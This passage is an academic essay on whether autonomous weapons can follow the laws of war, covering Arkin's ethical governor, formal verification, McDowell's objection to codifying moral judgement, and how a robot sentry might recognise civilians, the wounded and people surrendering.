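Legal readings also go beyond the words of a rule. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". Under the US Army's 1956 manual on land warfare, this prohibits assassination and also offering a reward for an enemy "dead or alive". The ban on rewards can't be worked out from the dictionary meaning of "treacherously", so a programmer needs a lawyer's current reading of each rule as well as its text.

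Arkin's group is more optimistic. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, uses first-order predicate logic, a standard logic for stating that things have properties or stand in relations to each other. They consider it sufficient because the laws of war and the rules of engagement state fairly clearly what they require and forbid. For healthcare and other domains that need deeper reasoning, they would prefer deontic logic, which has special operators for "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden". Arkin told Robohub that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". This is true of the measurable terms but not of "excessive", and most of the rules his group has demonstrated are about places on a map.

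### How the ethical governor works

Arkin developed the ethical governor in a project for the US Army Research Office. His final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" that limits what a robot may do. The governor sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. It is named after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. It can only allow a lethal action, change how the robot carries it out, or block it. Like Watt's device, it does not set the machine's goals.

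The governor stores each rule as a record that classifies it as a prohibition or an obligation, gives its origin, explains it in words for the human operator, and shows whether it is active on the current mission. The record also contains a logical form of the rule, which is the only part the program reasons with. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, while obligations come only from the rules of engagement. The design keeps the laws of war in long-term memory, which nobody can change without two keys, and the orders for a particular mission in short-term memory.

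One stored prohibition forbids attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science. Its logical form is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", which is true when the system has identified an enemy target near a cultural landmark. This condition prohibits attacking any such target, although the written rule protects only the landmark itself. An army may lawfully attack a tank parked close to a museum if it respects proportionality and the other rules, but the governor would always block the attack. The code is therefore stricter than the law, by an amount that depends on the distance the programmer chose for "near".

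The check on a proposed attack runs as follows.

1. The governor considers an attack only while the robot has authorisation to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and someone has accepted responsibility.
2. An evidence generator turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into assertions, such as "the target is in the kill zone". It produces them afresh in every cycle.
3. The governor compares its certainty about the target's identity with a threshold that people set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the robot holds its fire and may move to get a better view.
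4. It evaluates every active prohibition. If any is true, it blocks the attack and reports which rule was responsible. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot treats him as a noncombatant and calls friendly forces to take him prisoner, though recognising a surrender is a separate and harder problem.
5. It evaluates the active obligations and blocks the attack unless at least one is true.
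6. It looks for a weapon and a firing position that keep civilian harm within the permitted level. If there are none, it blocks the attack.

Arkin and colleagues write ρ for the proposed response and require that ρ never belong to the set of unethical lethal responses. The governor replaces any response in that set with a harmless one. This doesn't say much until someone specifies what is in the set, which is what the steps above do. Let E be the current evidence, F the active prohibitions and O the active obligations. Let λ be the certainty about the target and τ the threshold. The governor then permits ρ only if

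**λ ≥ τ, and ∀c ∈ F: ¬c(E, ρ), and ∃c ∈ O: c(E, ρ), and ∃(w, x): H(w, x) ≤ L(n).**

The system must be certain enough of its target, every prohibition must be false, and at least one obligation must be true. There must also be a weapon w and position x that violate no prohibition and whose expected civilian harm, H, is no greater than the limit L for a target of military importance n.

The laws of war mostly limit violence and do not order anyone to shoot, so the governor must allow fire only when an obligation requires it and no prohibition forbids it. If the machine fired whenever it was not prohibited from doing so, it would attack every lawful target it met. If the sentry at the depot is obliged only to return fire, it spares the man at the tree line, who has not fired, without having to work out whether he is surrendering.

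If a programmer leaves out an obligation, the sentry will sometimes fail to fire when its commander wanted it to, but if she leaves out a prohibition, it may shoot someone it should have spared. Missing evidence can be just as dangerous. When nobody has marked a clinic on the map, the evidence generator has no basis for reporting that the target is near one, and a program that treats unreported facts as false will allow the attack. It would be safer to require positive evidence that there is no clinic nearby, but a sentry that waited for this might hardly ever fire.

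Obligations also leave the robot no discretion. A soldier whose orders allow him to fire can often choose not to, but the robot attacks whenever the governor's conditions are met. Someone has to write any mercy into the system as a further prohibition.

### The convoy, the hospital and the taxi

Arkin's group tried the governor on a simulated drone. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues later reused one of the scenarios in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* to illustrate a scheme for scoring such weapons. The drone flies a set route and may attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside designated kill zones. In the second zone it identifies an enemy convoy. A regional hospital is a short distance to the west, an apartment building is to the north, and a lone taxi is parked directly to the south.

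The control software proposes an attack, as it does for every enemy it identifies. The convoy is inside the kill zone and can be attacked without damaging the hospital, so no prohibition applies at this stage. One obligation, "Enemy convoys must be engaged", applies. The governor therefore chooses a weapon and where to aim it.

The program uses a table that grades the military importance of a target from 1 to 5. Grade 1 allows no collateral damage, grade 2 a low level, grades 3 and 4 a medium level, and grade 5 a high level. The convoy is grade 2. The program starts with the most effective weapon on board, a 500-pound guided bomb with a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, and searches for points where the bomb could land and still destroy the convoy. It rejects points where the blast would damage the hospital, which is prohibited, or the crowded apartment building, which would be too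 much harm for a grade 2 target. It then finds a point that spares both buildings but could kill anyone in the taxi, and it permits the attack.

The search procedure is more worrying than the numbers, which the designers invented for the demonstration. It stops at the first weapon that passes, so it finds the least harmful way to use the bomb but never compares the bomb with a less harmful weapon. The drone also carries four Hellfire missiles, each with a 20% chance of destroying the convoy. In the demonstration's figures, a Hellfire endangers civilians within 20 feet and the bomb endangers them within 2,000. If the missiles' chances are independent, firing all four gives about a 59% chance of destroying the convoy (1 − 0.8⁴).

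Under Article 57, somebody ought to consider whether sparing whoever is in the taxi is worth accepting 59% instead of 90%, but the program never reaches that question. There is also the problem of how to weigh those lives against the convoy, for which the table simply gives a grade.

The same figures show a gap in the hospital rule. The bomb damages buildings within 500 feet but endangers civilians within 2,000. If it lands 600 feet from the hospital, it endangers the patients without damaging the building. A prohibition on damaging the building would not prevent this attack. Only the estimate of civilian casualties could, and only if the system knows the patients are there.

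In another scenario, loosely based on a real event, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocks the attack because its designers classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The law probably would not classify every cemetery that way, since Article 53 protects monuments, works of art and places of worship that belong to the heritage of peoples. Many people would still be glad that the drone held its fire. But if the same soldiers had buried their friend in an open field, this rule would not have protected them. A human pilot who hesitated would probably do so because of the funeral, which nothing in the governor's evidence represents.

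### What a proof can establish

Because the governor follows explicit rules, engineers can use formal verification as well as testing. They state a requirement precisely and prove mathematically that the program meets it. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes model checking as the most popular method. In model checking, software checks the requirement against every possible run of the system.

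A suitable requirement for the sentry would be that no firing command reaches the gun while a prohibition is true. Twenty yes-or-no assertions in the evidence can combine in 1,048,576 ways, which is too many to stage on a test range, but a computer can check them all. A model checker can also search sequences of events. For example, the man might drop his rifle and raise both hands just after the sentry completes its checks, and the gun might fire before the next cycle begins. Examiners might run thousands of trials without hitting that timing, but a model checker will find it if the engineers have included timing in the model.

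A proof of this kind does not check whether the inputs are accurate. Charisi and colleagues describe a software agent by Dennis and others that ranks principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", and chooses the least unethical action. Other components report which principles each action would violate. Engineers could prove that the agent never picks an action when those reports show a better one. If a component wrongly reports that an occupied house is empty, the agent may choose to demolish it, and the proof will still be correct.

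The governor has the same weakness. Suppose its threshold for identifying a fighter is 95% certainty and its certainty figures are accurate. Among targets that only just reach the threshold, one in twenty is not a fighter, even though the program has followed its rules every time. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that accurate identification is not yet possible in most situations, but they assume that engineers will eventually achieve it. They expect machines to surpass people because machines can have more kinds of sensors and process far more data.

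Verification also cannot show that the rules are the right ones. Confirming that the requirements are what people want is a separate task, which engineers call validation. Engineers might prove that the sentry never fires at anyone within 50 metres of a clinic, but that rule would not protect a visitor standing 60 metres away.

Arkin's group made some provision for false inputs. After an attack, a component called the ethical adaptor compares the harm that the robot observes or learns about with the harm it predicted. If the actual harm is significantly greater, the adaptor adds to a score called "guilt", though the name does not imply that the robot feels anything. As the score rises, the adaptor switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. Once the score reaches its maximum of 100, the robot may not fire again until people have reviewed what happened, unless an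 operator takes responsibility for overriding the restriction.

In one simulation the drone predicted no civilian harm, but its bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building. Its guilt score rose by 57.75 points. Only 1.5 of these were for the deaths themselves, while 37.5 were for exceeding the number of deaths that the target's importance allowed and 18.75 were for the damage to the building. Arkin and colleagues say they chose the weights arbitrarily, and better ones would be easy to find. The more basic limitation is that the adaptor reacts only after people have died and someone has noticed. In the simulation, ground troops found the two bodies.

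### The objection that moral competence cannot be written down

Engineers could fix many of these faults by adding rules that require the governor to compare weapons, protect patients as well as buildings, and recognise funerals wherever they take place. Some philosophers think the nature of moral knowledge would make this work endless.

The argument comes from John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979), which is about human virtue and doesn't mention machines. McDowell starts from the idea that a kind person can reliably see what kindness requires in a particular situation. If rules could express everything she knows, someone could apply them mechanically and always reach her verdicts. McDowell thinks that however subtle the rules are, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically gives a plainly wrong answer. The kind person will recognise the mistake when she meets such a case,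 so she must have known something the rules left out.

McDowell draws on Wittgenstein to reject the idea that a kind person must have a complete set of rules in her head, even if she can't state it. A pupil who has learned to add two writes 996, 998, 1000 and then 1004, and insists that he is carrying on in the same way. He could also misapply any further rule his teacher gives him. If people can go on correctly in arithmetic without an inner rule that guarantees it, we need not suppose that kindness depends on one.

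Suppose the sentry has to fire at anyone who points a weapon at the depot's guards. A fighter who wants to surrender walks towards them holding out his rifle, and the barrel happens to point their way. The programmer adds an exception for people who hold a rifle away from the trigger. Then a man approaches with one hand near the barrel and the other hidden behind the stock. A sensible guard would consider how fast the man is walking, whether he is shouting, and what has just happened to the rest of his unit, but the guard probably couldn't list in advance everything that might matter.

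Purves, Jenkins and Strawser applied McDowell's point to autonomous weapons, arguing that if nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules, a machine that only follows rules cannot match a person who has such judgement. Andreas Matthias made a related argument in 2011. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, which he co-wrote with Charisi and others, summarises it as follows. The meaning of an abstract moral term depends on its context, so programmers cannot provide for every interpretation. At best they can implement the term in a reduced form, preferably with one clear meaning. The governor's distance for "near a cultural landmark" is one such reduction.

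Laws also refer to and qualify one another. To apply a rule about hospitals, a soldier has to know when a hospital loses its protection, what warning he must give, and whether his orders are stricter than the treaty. Lawyers learn to treat some rules as more important than others without ranking them all, but a programmer has to specify the full ranking or accept that her rules will sometimes conflict.

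The objection is convincing as an account of what a wise soldier knows, but it is less clear that a machine needs to know the same things to be certified. McDowell claims that no set of rules will reproduce all of a good person's verdicts, but rules that fail to do so can still be safe to follow.

#### A cautious subset of rules

The laws of war allow soldiers to spare most lawful targets. A machine can therefore comply by attacking only in a few clear cases, though it will then hold its fire in many others where a good soldier would rightly shoot. The sentry might fire only at someone who has already shot at the depot from inside an evacuated zone and is still aiming at it. It can follow this rule without a general definition of a combatant. Charisi and colleagues similarly consider explicit rules best suited to limited domains where designers can predict the context.

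Cautious rules have exceptions too, as McDowell could point out. A patrol from the sentry's own army, lost in the dark, might fire on the depot by mistake. Such exceptions don't make the rules useless. The rules' safety depends on how often the exceptions occur, which someone can try to measure. An authority that allowed no wrongful deaths would have to reject the sentry, but it would probably have to reject human guards too.

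The greater problem is that raiders who work out the sentry's rules can walk past it without firing a shot. Its commander will then want to loosen the rules, and each time he does, the sentry will meet more of the cases McDowell had in mind. Cautious rules are a good reply for a machine with a narrow job, but a weaker one as the job gets wider. They also support only a modest certificate, because a machine that avoids wrongful attacks by avoiding most attacks has not shown that it can do a soldier's work.

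#### Learning without explicit rules

McDowell's kind person learned kindness from examples and corrections rather than from a rulebook, and engineers can train software in a roughly similar way. Charisi and colleagues describe a system by Anderson and Anderson that receives pairs of actions and a judgement of which is more ethical. Each action has scores for features such as harm and benefit, and the system works out a general principle from the examples. Abel and others rewarded a program for choosing the more moral of two actions and penalised it for choosing the other.

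In a sense, a trained program still follows rules, because it runs on a computer, but those rules may consist of millions of numbers that nobody could state as moral principles. If such a program matched a good soldier's verdicts, then either moral knowledge can be codified after all or McDowell's claim applies only to rules that people could write down and understand. A certifier would not have to decide which, because the machine would behave the same either way.

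Designers who train a system still make moral choices. Charisi and colleagues point out that somebody has to decide which features of the data the system uses, and that this is already partly a choice of moral theory. A system that receives only the consequences of each action cannot learn that intentions matter. They also think it is hard to certify that a trained system meets any given requirement, because it works like a black box that usually gives the right answer without showing why. In their view, this probably makes learned solutions unsuitable for critical systems. Explicit rules are inadequate because they have to be something people can state, but this also allows engineers to prove things about them.

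One compromise combines the two methods. Charisi and colleagues suggest that a system could learn to recognise the ethical implications of its actions and then apply written principles to them. They also suggest keeping decisions that could kill people under a policy that humans wrote in advance. For the sentry, trained software would report "armed", "firing" or "hands raised", and a governor would use a short list of cautious rules to decide whether the gun may fire. Engineers could prove that the governor obeys its list, but not that the man really has his hands up, so sparing the right people would depend on how reliably the trained software recognises them.

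## Recognising civilians, the wounded and people who surrender

Civilians have no common appearance that software could learn to recognise, as it can with rifles. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) sets out how the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reads the law. In a war between states, civilians are all those who neither belong to the armed forces nor take part in a *levée en masse*, a spontaneous rising of the inhabitants against an invader. Whether someone belongs to a state's forces depends largely on the state's rules for recruitment and discharge. In a civil war, an armed group's forces consist only of people with a "continuous combat function", meaning that their lasting job is to take a direct part in the fighting. On this reading, the group's bookkeeper is a civilian even if he owns a pistol.

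Being a combatant is therefore a legal status. A uniform is evidence of that status, but it can mislead. An army doctor wears a uniform but is protected from attack, and a fighter does not become a civilian by leaving his uniform at home. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, suggests that a robot might identify enemy troops by looking for human-sized heat sources within half a metre of a firearm's radar reflection. He thinks this may work in some settings, but at the depot it would identify every farmer carrying a rifle as an enemy soldier.

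Suppose the sentry recognises a man who fired at the depot last night and is now hoeing a field. If he is a fighter in an armed group, the army may still attack him. If he is a civilian who joined in once, he regained his protection once he withdrew from that attack. The ICRC calls this the "revolving door" of civilian protection and regards it as an intended part of the law, because even repeated participation does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next. Since the fighter and the civilian look the same while hoeing, a cautious requirement would forbid the sentry to fire on anyone for what he did earlier.

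### Taking a direct part in hostilities

The treaties remove a civilian's protection while he takes a direct part in hostilities, but they do not define direct participation. Melzer's guidance on the term came out of five meetings between 2003 and 2008, each with 40 to 50 legal experts. The experts disagreed on several points, and the guidance does not bind states. It sets three criteria that an act must meet to count as direct participation.

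To meet the **threshold of harm**, an act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects protected from attack. The harm need not have happened yet, and the act need not involve a weapon. Clearing the enemy's mines is enough. A machine could observe a muzzle flash or a man burying something in a road. It would have more trouble with a case the experts discussed, in which a woman kept peeking into a building to show attackers where soldiers had taken cover, because a camera would show only a woman looking into a building.

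Direct causation means that the act must cause the harm in one step, or be an integral part of a specific operation that does. Driving ammunition to a gun at the front meets this test, as does planting a homemade bomb, but driving ammunition from a factory to a port or assembling the bomb in a workshop does not. A machine could record how near a truck is to the guns and which way it is heading, but the ICRC warns that distance is only an indication. A cook who brings soldiers food during a battle is close to the harm without directly causing it, while someone who set a bomb's timer directly causes the harm but may be far away. To judge causation, the machine needs to know which operation an act belongs to, and sensors on a gun will rarely show that.

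To count as taking part in hostilities, an act must have a **belligerent nexus**, meaning that it is designed to support one side by harming the other. Refugees who block a road may delay an army as much as villagers who block it to help insurgents escape, but only the villagers are taking part. The experts agreed almost unanimously that nobody can reliably determine motives in a split-second decision, so this criterion concerns the purpose that an observer could reasonably see in the act. A machine would therefore have to understand the situation, and a picture of the blocked road may show no difference between the refugees and the villagers.

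Even someone who is shooting may be a protected civilian. According to the ICRC, a civilian who shoots at soldiers to stop them looting his house is not taking part in hostilities. If the looters came from the depot, a sentry that fired back to defend them would kill someone who had never lost his protection.

A cautious set of rules avoids many of these problems. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026, Texas National Security Review) proposes that, in conflicts where fighters and civilians look alike, the test should be whether a person is armed and whether he is aiming the weapon at friendly forces or protected people. Lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by phone would count as civilians unless there was conclusive evidence against them.

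### How much doubt protects a person

Under Article 50, a person counts as a civilian "in case of doubt", but the article doesn't specify how much doubt. The ICRC gives no number either. It rejects the strict standard of a criminal trial and asks for the certainty that an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. Relevant factors include the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision would do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people.

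States have not agreed on a threshold of doubt either. Mina Radončić and Ash Stanley-Ryan survey their positions in the Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025). One state declared when it ratified the protocol that only "substantial doubt" counts. Another state's manual tells its forces to treat a person as a civilian until they are sure he is not one. A third state weighs any remaining doubt against the consequences of not attacking. The scholar Michael Schmitt would reverse the presumption when the doubt is about a civilian's conduct, so that the attacker could presume the civilian is taking part in hostilities.

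The United States used to deny that customary law contained such a presumption, and worried that fighters would exploit it. Its revised manual, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, requires commanders to presume that a potential target is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective. According to the legal site Lawfare, no authority or scholar now claims that any doubt at all rules out an attack.

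An engineer still needs a threshold, and simple decision theory shows what she would be choosing. Let *p* be the probability that the person is a lawful target, *C* the badness of killing someone who is not, and *B* the badness of sparing someone who is. Firing does less expected harm than holding fire only if

**p > C / (B + C).**

If killing a civilian is 19 times as bad as sparing a fighter, the threshold is 95%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. A state that weighs doubt against the consequences of not attacking lets *B* rise with the importance of the target, so for a man who may be carrying a bomb into a barracks, the ratio might fall to 4 and the threshold to 80%. A state that insists on being sure keeps the threshold high whatever is at stake.

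The confidence figure also has to measure how likely it is that the person is a soldier. Software can be 99% certain that an object is a rifle and have no information about whether its owner is a soldier. The risk to the attacker's own forces also counts for less when a sentry gun is on guard, because hesitating may lose the army a gun rather than a conscript's life. The gun should therefore need better evidence than a conscript before firing, unless it is protecting soldiers.

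### The wounded

A wound protects a fighter under Article 41 only if it leaves him unable to defend himself. A man who has lost a foot but is still shooting remains a lawful target. Wood writes that the duty to recognise incapacity depends on what the attacker can reasonably know. A soldier clearing a trench can look at a man and hear him scream, but a pilot strafing it can't. Courts judge both on the information reasonably available to them at the time, which lawyers call the Rendulic rule.

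The depot sentry is more like the soldier in the trench. It can also record that it has just hit someone, which the pilot often doesn't know. A man lying still may be unconscious or taking aim, and a thermal camera will not always show which. The requirement could make the sentry stop after each short burst and fire again at a fallen person only if he points a weapon or reaches for one. Some wounded men will reach for a rifle to throw it away, and the sentry will probably shoot a few of them.

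### Why surrender is hard to recognise

To recognise surrender, a robot has to identify what people are doing as well as what they are. Sparrow thought in 2015 that this would be beyond robots in many settings for years, perhaps decades. Machine vision has improved a great deal since then, but he also doubted it because the signals vary between countries and between kinds of unit, a problem that depends less on engineering. Tank crews surrender by turning the turret to the rear, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the tank. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag while its crew comes on deck. Sparrow finds no widely agreed signal for aircraft in combat, though Wood cites an ICRC commentary according to which pilots can surrender by waggling their wings.

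The two sides may also understand the conventions differently, so Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. A person who surrenders intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control, and he wants the enemy to see this so plainly that missing it would be negligent. If his intention to stop is genuine, giving the signal is itself the surrender, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise. He is then no longer a lawful target.

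Some people pretend to surrender, which is a standard case of perfidy, the abuse of the law's protections for military advantage. If a machine accepted every signal of surrender, its enemies could put their hands up whenever it came near and resume fighting when it left. But to stop accepting signals from people who had tricked it, the machine would need strong grounds for thinking that they had meant to deceive it before and meant to again.

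Sparrow thinks that even people who surrender honestly may take up arms again after a reasonable time if the machine cannot take prisoners and no troops arrive to do so. He fears that armies would then suspect every surrender to a machine, which he says would be disastrous.

### How reliable, and whether the problem can be avoided

Sparrow describes three standards of reliability and does not choose between them. Under the *empirical standard*, the machine must recognise surrender about as well as soldiers actually do. Under the *reasonable expectation standard*, it must do as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, which is a higher standard because real soldiers are sometimes negligent. The third standard is *perfection*, which in practice means close to 100% accuracy. It is based on the idea that soldiers have a duty never to attack someone who has surrendered, even if nobody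 blames them for an honest mistake. Sparrow thinks consequentialists should accept the empirical standard, while those who believe in duties to each person should require at least the reasonable expectation standard. He thinks a case can be made for requiring perfection from machines, since there is no obvious upper limit on how well they could perform.

The reasonable-expectation standard fits Article 41 best, because the article protects anyone whom the attacker should recognise as out of the fight. It is also practical to test, since examiners could ask attentive soldiers, standing where the sentry stands, whether they see a surrender. Examiners should not show the soldiers only the machine's video, because a poor camera would then lower the standard. The empirical standard requires knowing how often soldiers shoot people who are surrendering, and few armies are likely to have recorded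 this.

He also considers four ways to avoid the problem. One is to make the robot ask a person before it attacks. It would have to ask every time, because if it asked only when it detected a possible surrender, it would not ask about the surrenders it missed. Sparrow objects that such a robot would no longer be an autonomous weapon, and that it would lose the abilities that are the main reasons for wanting autonomy, which are fighting without communications and acting faster than people can decide. His objection is weaker for the depot, where the army can run a cable to the guardroom, though an operator may still be too slow.

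John Canning advocated another approach, which is to restrict the robot's targets or weapons. A robot that attacks only uncrewed machines does not need to recognise surrender, but Sparrow thinks few armies would want one. A robot that attacks only people who are firing would also avoid attacking those who surrender, but the enemy would soon learn to stop firing when it approached, and this tactic would not be perfidy. Aiming only at weapons, or using "non-lethal" ammunition, reduces the danger without removing it. A rubber bullet can kill a person if it hits the temple, and someone who has surrendered has a right not to be shot with non-lethal ammunition either.

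Armies could also agree on an electronic surrender beacon. Sparrow finds this plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, but not for every infantryman, and he calls it "wildly implausible" for insurgents. The beacon would solve the problem only if it became the sole way to surrender to a machine, so a soldier who had lost his could not surrender to one. Sparrow thinks it is debatable whether that would be acceptable.

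He is most hopeful about confining the machines to suitable domains. Submarines, warships and tanks give signals that a machine might detect reliably, and in air combat the problem rarely arises. Infantry in towns and jungles are the hardest case. He expects even this solution to severely restrict the use of autonomous weapons, and it doesn't help with a robot sentry that must watch for people on foot.

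Where a machine cannot reliably recognise surrender, Sparrow distinguishes a "tight leash" from a "long leash". A torpedo is on a tight leash, but it may run for up to 40 minutes after launch, and its target's crew might surrender in that time. Sparrow would call their deaths a tragedy but not a crime, because the person who fired it had checked the target. A machine on a long leash waits or wanders and picks targets that nobody has checked, and Sparrow says he remains "conflicted" about this case. The sentry is on a long leash even though it never leaves its post, because its commander may have switched it on weeks before the man walks out of the trees.

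### A requirement sheet for the depot

The norm is "do not attack a person who clearly shows an intention to surrender". The sheet below turns it into requirements for the depot sentry, which has a loudspeaker and a line to a guardroom. Soldiers from the guardroom can reach the tree line in ten minutes. All the numbers are invented.

| Line | Requirement | Moral choice? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear signals | Do not fire at a person who lays down his weapon and raises both hands, shows a white flag, or calls out in a listed language that he surrenders. | Partly. The signals are internationally recognised, but someone has to choose the languages. |
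| 2. Partial signals | Treat one raised hand, or a rifle held by the barrel, as a possible surrender. Block the gun and tell the person to put the weapon down. | **Yes.** The guards accept more risk to give him a second chance. |
| 3. Range and visibility | Recognise clear signals out to 150 m by day and 100 m at night. In smoke, rain or fog, never fire farther than the sentry can recognise them. | **Yes.** Attackers can come closer in bad weather. |
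| 4. Time to respond | Block the gun within 0.2 seconds of recognising a signal. | No. The hardware sets the limit. |
| 5. Time to surrender | Before firing at anyone who is not attacking, give a spoken warning and wait five seconds. | **Yes.** The wait favours the target over the guards. |
| 6. Default when uncertain | If the estimated chance of surrender is 2% or more, hold fire and call the guardroom. | **Yes.** The figure sets the relative badness of the two mistakes. |
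| 7. End of protection | Protection ends if the person attacks or aims at someone. Walking away does not end it before soldiers arrive. | **Yes**, for walking away. The rest follows Article 41. |
| 8. Feigned surrender | Fire back only at those who attack. Send the recording to the guardroom and treat the next signal as genuine. | **Yes.** Honest people keep their protection after others cheat. |
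| 9. Mixed groups | Protect each person who signals. Fire at an attacker near him only if the line of fire misses him by two metres. | **Yes.** The margin trades his safety against the guards'. |

Line 5 is stricter than the law, which does not generally require soldiers to offer an enemy the chance to surrender before they attack. The five-second wait is based on distance. A man running at 6 metres per second covers 30 metres in that time, so if he starts 80 metres away, he is still 50 metres away when the sentry may first fire. If the wait were 15 seconds, he would already be inside the depot.

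Line 6 is also stricter than the law. The 2% figure implies that killing a man who is surrendering is 49 times as bad as sparing one who is not. According to the ICRC, soldiers are lawful targets until they meet the conditions for an exception, such as surrender. So the presumption that protects someone who may be a farmer does not protect a known enemy soldier who may be surrendering. An authority could defend a higher figure for people in enemy uniform, but only if it trusted the sentry to recognise the uniform.

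Raiders could exploit line 8 by pretending to surrender every night. The alternative is to let the machine decide that certain people's surrenders are no longer sincere, and Sparrow gives good reason to doubt that it could. Under the sheet, the officer who sees the recording decides how to respond and can send soldiers.

Mixed groups are difficult because Article 41 protects people individually. If two of five men raise their hands and the other three keep shooting, the three remain lawful targets. The proportionality rule covers harm to civilians, not to surrendering soldiers, so nobody can derive the two-metre margin from the treaty. Bystanders need a margin too. The ICRC's experts discussed a woman who shielded two fighters with her billowing robe while they shot from behind her. The ICRC would count this as direct participation if she chose to do it, but not if the fighters physically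 forced her, and the sentry cannot see whether they did.

Line 2 applies to the man at the tree line, so the sentry blocks its gun, tells him to put the rifle down and alerts the guardroom. If he is surrendering, or is a farmer who understands the order, he will probably obey. If he only stands there, the gun stays blocked until soldiers arrive. If he was signalling to raiders and they open fire, the sentry may shoot at them, but it may shoot at him only if he attacks or aims at someone. A human guard might lawfully have shot him earlier for directing the raid, but the sheet does not allow the sentry to do so.

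### What distinction demands

Wood argues that critics hold autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than the law does. The legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants applies to attacks, not to the weapons themselves. A bomb cannot make that distinction, so the person who drops it must. Likewise, a machine that recognises people badly is lawful to use in some places and unlawful in others. Wood adds that the vast majority of autonomous weapons attack objects such as missiles, aircraft, ships and tanks, often where there are no civilian objects to confuse with them. An anti-tank weapon might mistake a bulldozer for a tank, so its commander has to know whether there are bulldozers in the area.

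Wood argues that a machine wouldn't have to read minds to recognise surrender, because the law requires the person surrendering to express his intention clearly. A machine can learn to recognise a man who lays down his weapon and raises his hands. This is a fair argument, but it doesn't deal with feigned surrender. Wood adds that some deployed systems can already recognise surrender. His evidence is press and legal commentary on claims made for South Korean sentry guns, which is much weaker than a measured recognition rate.

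Wood lists Sparrow's paper among those that confuse a weapon with its uses. That seems unfair, since Sparrow accepts autonomous weapons against submerged submarines and aircraft in flight, and allows that tight restrictions may make others acceptable. Wood concedes in a footnote that autonomous weapons will arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, or else limits on their use to compensate. The two largely agree about weapons that attack objects far from civilians.

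They differ over machines like the sentry. Sparrow answers for the critics that a low expected error rate may not be enough. If the duty to take precautions is owed to the particular person being targeted, a calculation the commander made weeks earlier does not fulfil it, because nobody has checked whether that person is surrendering. Sending out a machine that will miss a person's signal of surrender may also come close to ordering "no quarter", meaning no survivors, which the law forbids. Sparrow admits that this depends on whether the ban requires armies to safeguard the chance to surrender or only forbids them from deliberately denying it.

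The critics' standard is not especially strict when the robot at the depot is compared with a human guard, who would have seen the raised hand from 80 metres. Wood could answer that his pilot cannot see a raised hand either and breaks no law, but the fair comparison is with the guard, because the army could have posted one there.

Wood's hardest example is an enemy headquarters with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed drone would pick out the soldiers by their uniforms, but it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle, and its commander expects it to kill three to five of the civilians. Wood argues that the commander must use the drone, because the law requires him to minimise civilian harm. He answers the objection that the drone would be aiming at cleaners by arguing that only people can carry out attacks, and that the commander is attacking the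 headquarters.

If the bomb is the only alternative, it is hard to disagree with him about which weapon to use. An authority could perhaps certify the drone as a lawful weapon for that building, but not that it behaves like a good soldier, because a good soldier would not shoot cleaners for holding mops, even where a bomb would have killed more of them.

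## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

A machine that has found a lawful target may still have to hold its fire because of the people nearby. Suppose raiders park a truck with a rocket launcher beside a farmhouse two kilometres from the depot and open fire. The launcher is plainly a military objective, and the army's autonomous drone overhead could destroy it, but a family is sheltering in the farmhouse.

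Two rules protect the family. The precautions rule requires the attacker to compare the feasible ways of attacking, while the proportionality rule judges the chosen attack by itself. An attack can satisfy one rule and break the other. Even the drone's smallest missile may do too much harm to the farmhouse to be proportionate. Dropping a bomb, even if proportionate, is unlawful if the missile would do the same job with less harm.

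The word "feasible" gives the attacker considerable discretion. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) quotes the usual definition, "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances, including military ones. On their reading, an attacker has to choose the less harmful method only if he loses no military advantage by doing so. He may not bomb an electrical substation if cutting the transmission lines would disrupt the enemy's command just as well and endanger fewer civilians. If cutting the lines would work only half as often, he may apparently still bomb the substation, provided the harm isn't excessive.

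### Who decides what is excessive

The treaty doesn't define "excessive". Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable military commander would have thought, knowing what the actual commander knew. A much-cited version of this standard comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. According to *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), a summary by the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the judges asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, who made sensible use of what he could find out, would have foreseen excessive harm to civilians. The judges did not say that this person has to be a commander.

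The judges also held that the rule concerns what the attacker expected, regardless of what happened afterwards. Half the victims of one shelling were soldiers, but the judges still found that the civilian harm expected when the attack was planned was clearly excessive. The same principle can excuse an attacker. In an example from Schmitt and Thurnher, an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but unpredictably causes fifteen has not broken the rule if five would have been acceptable.

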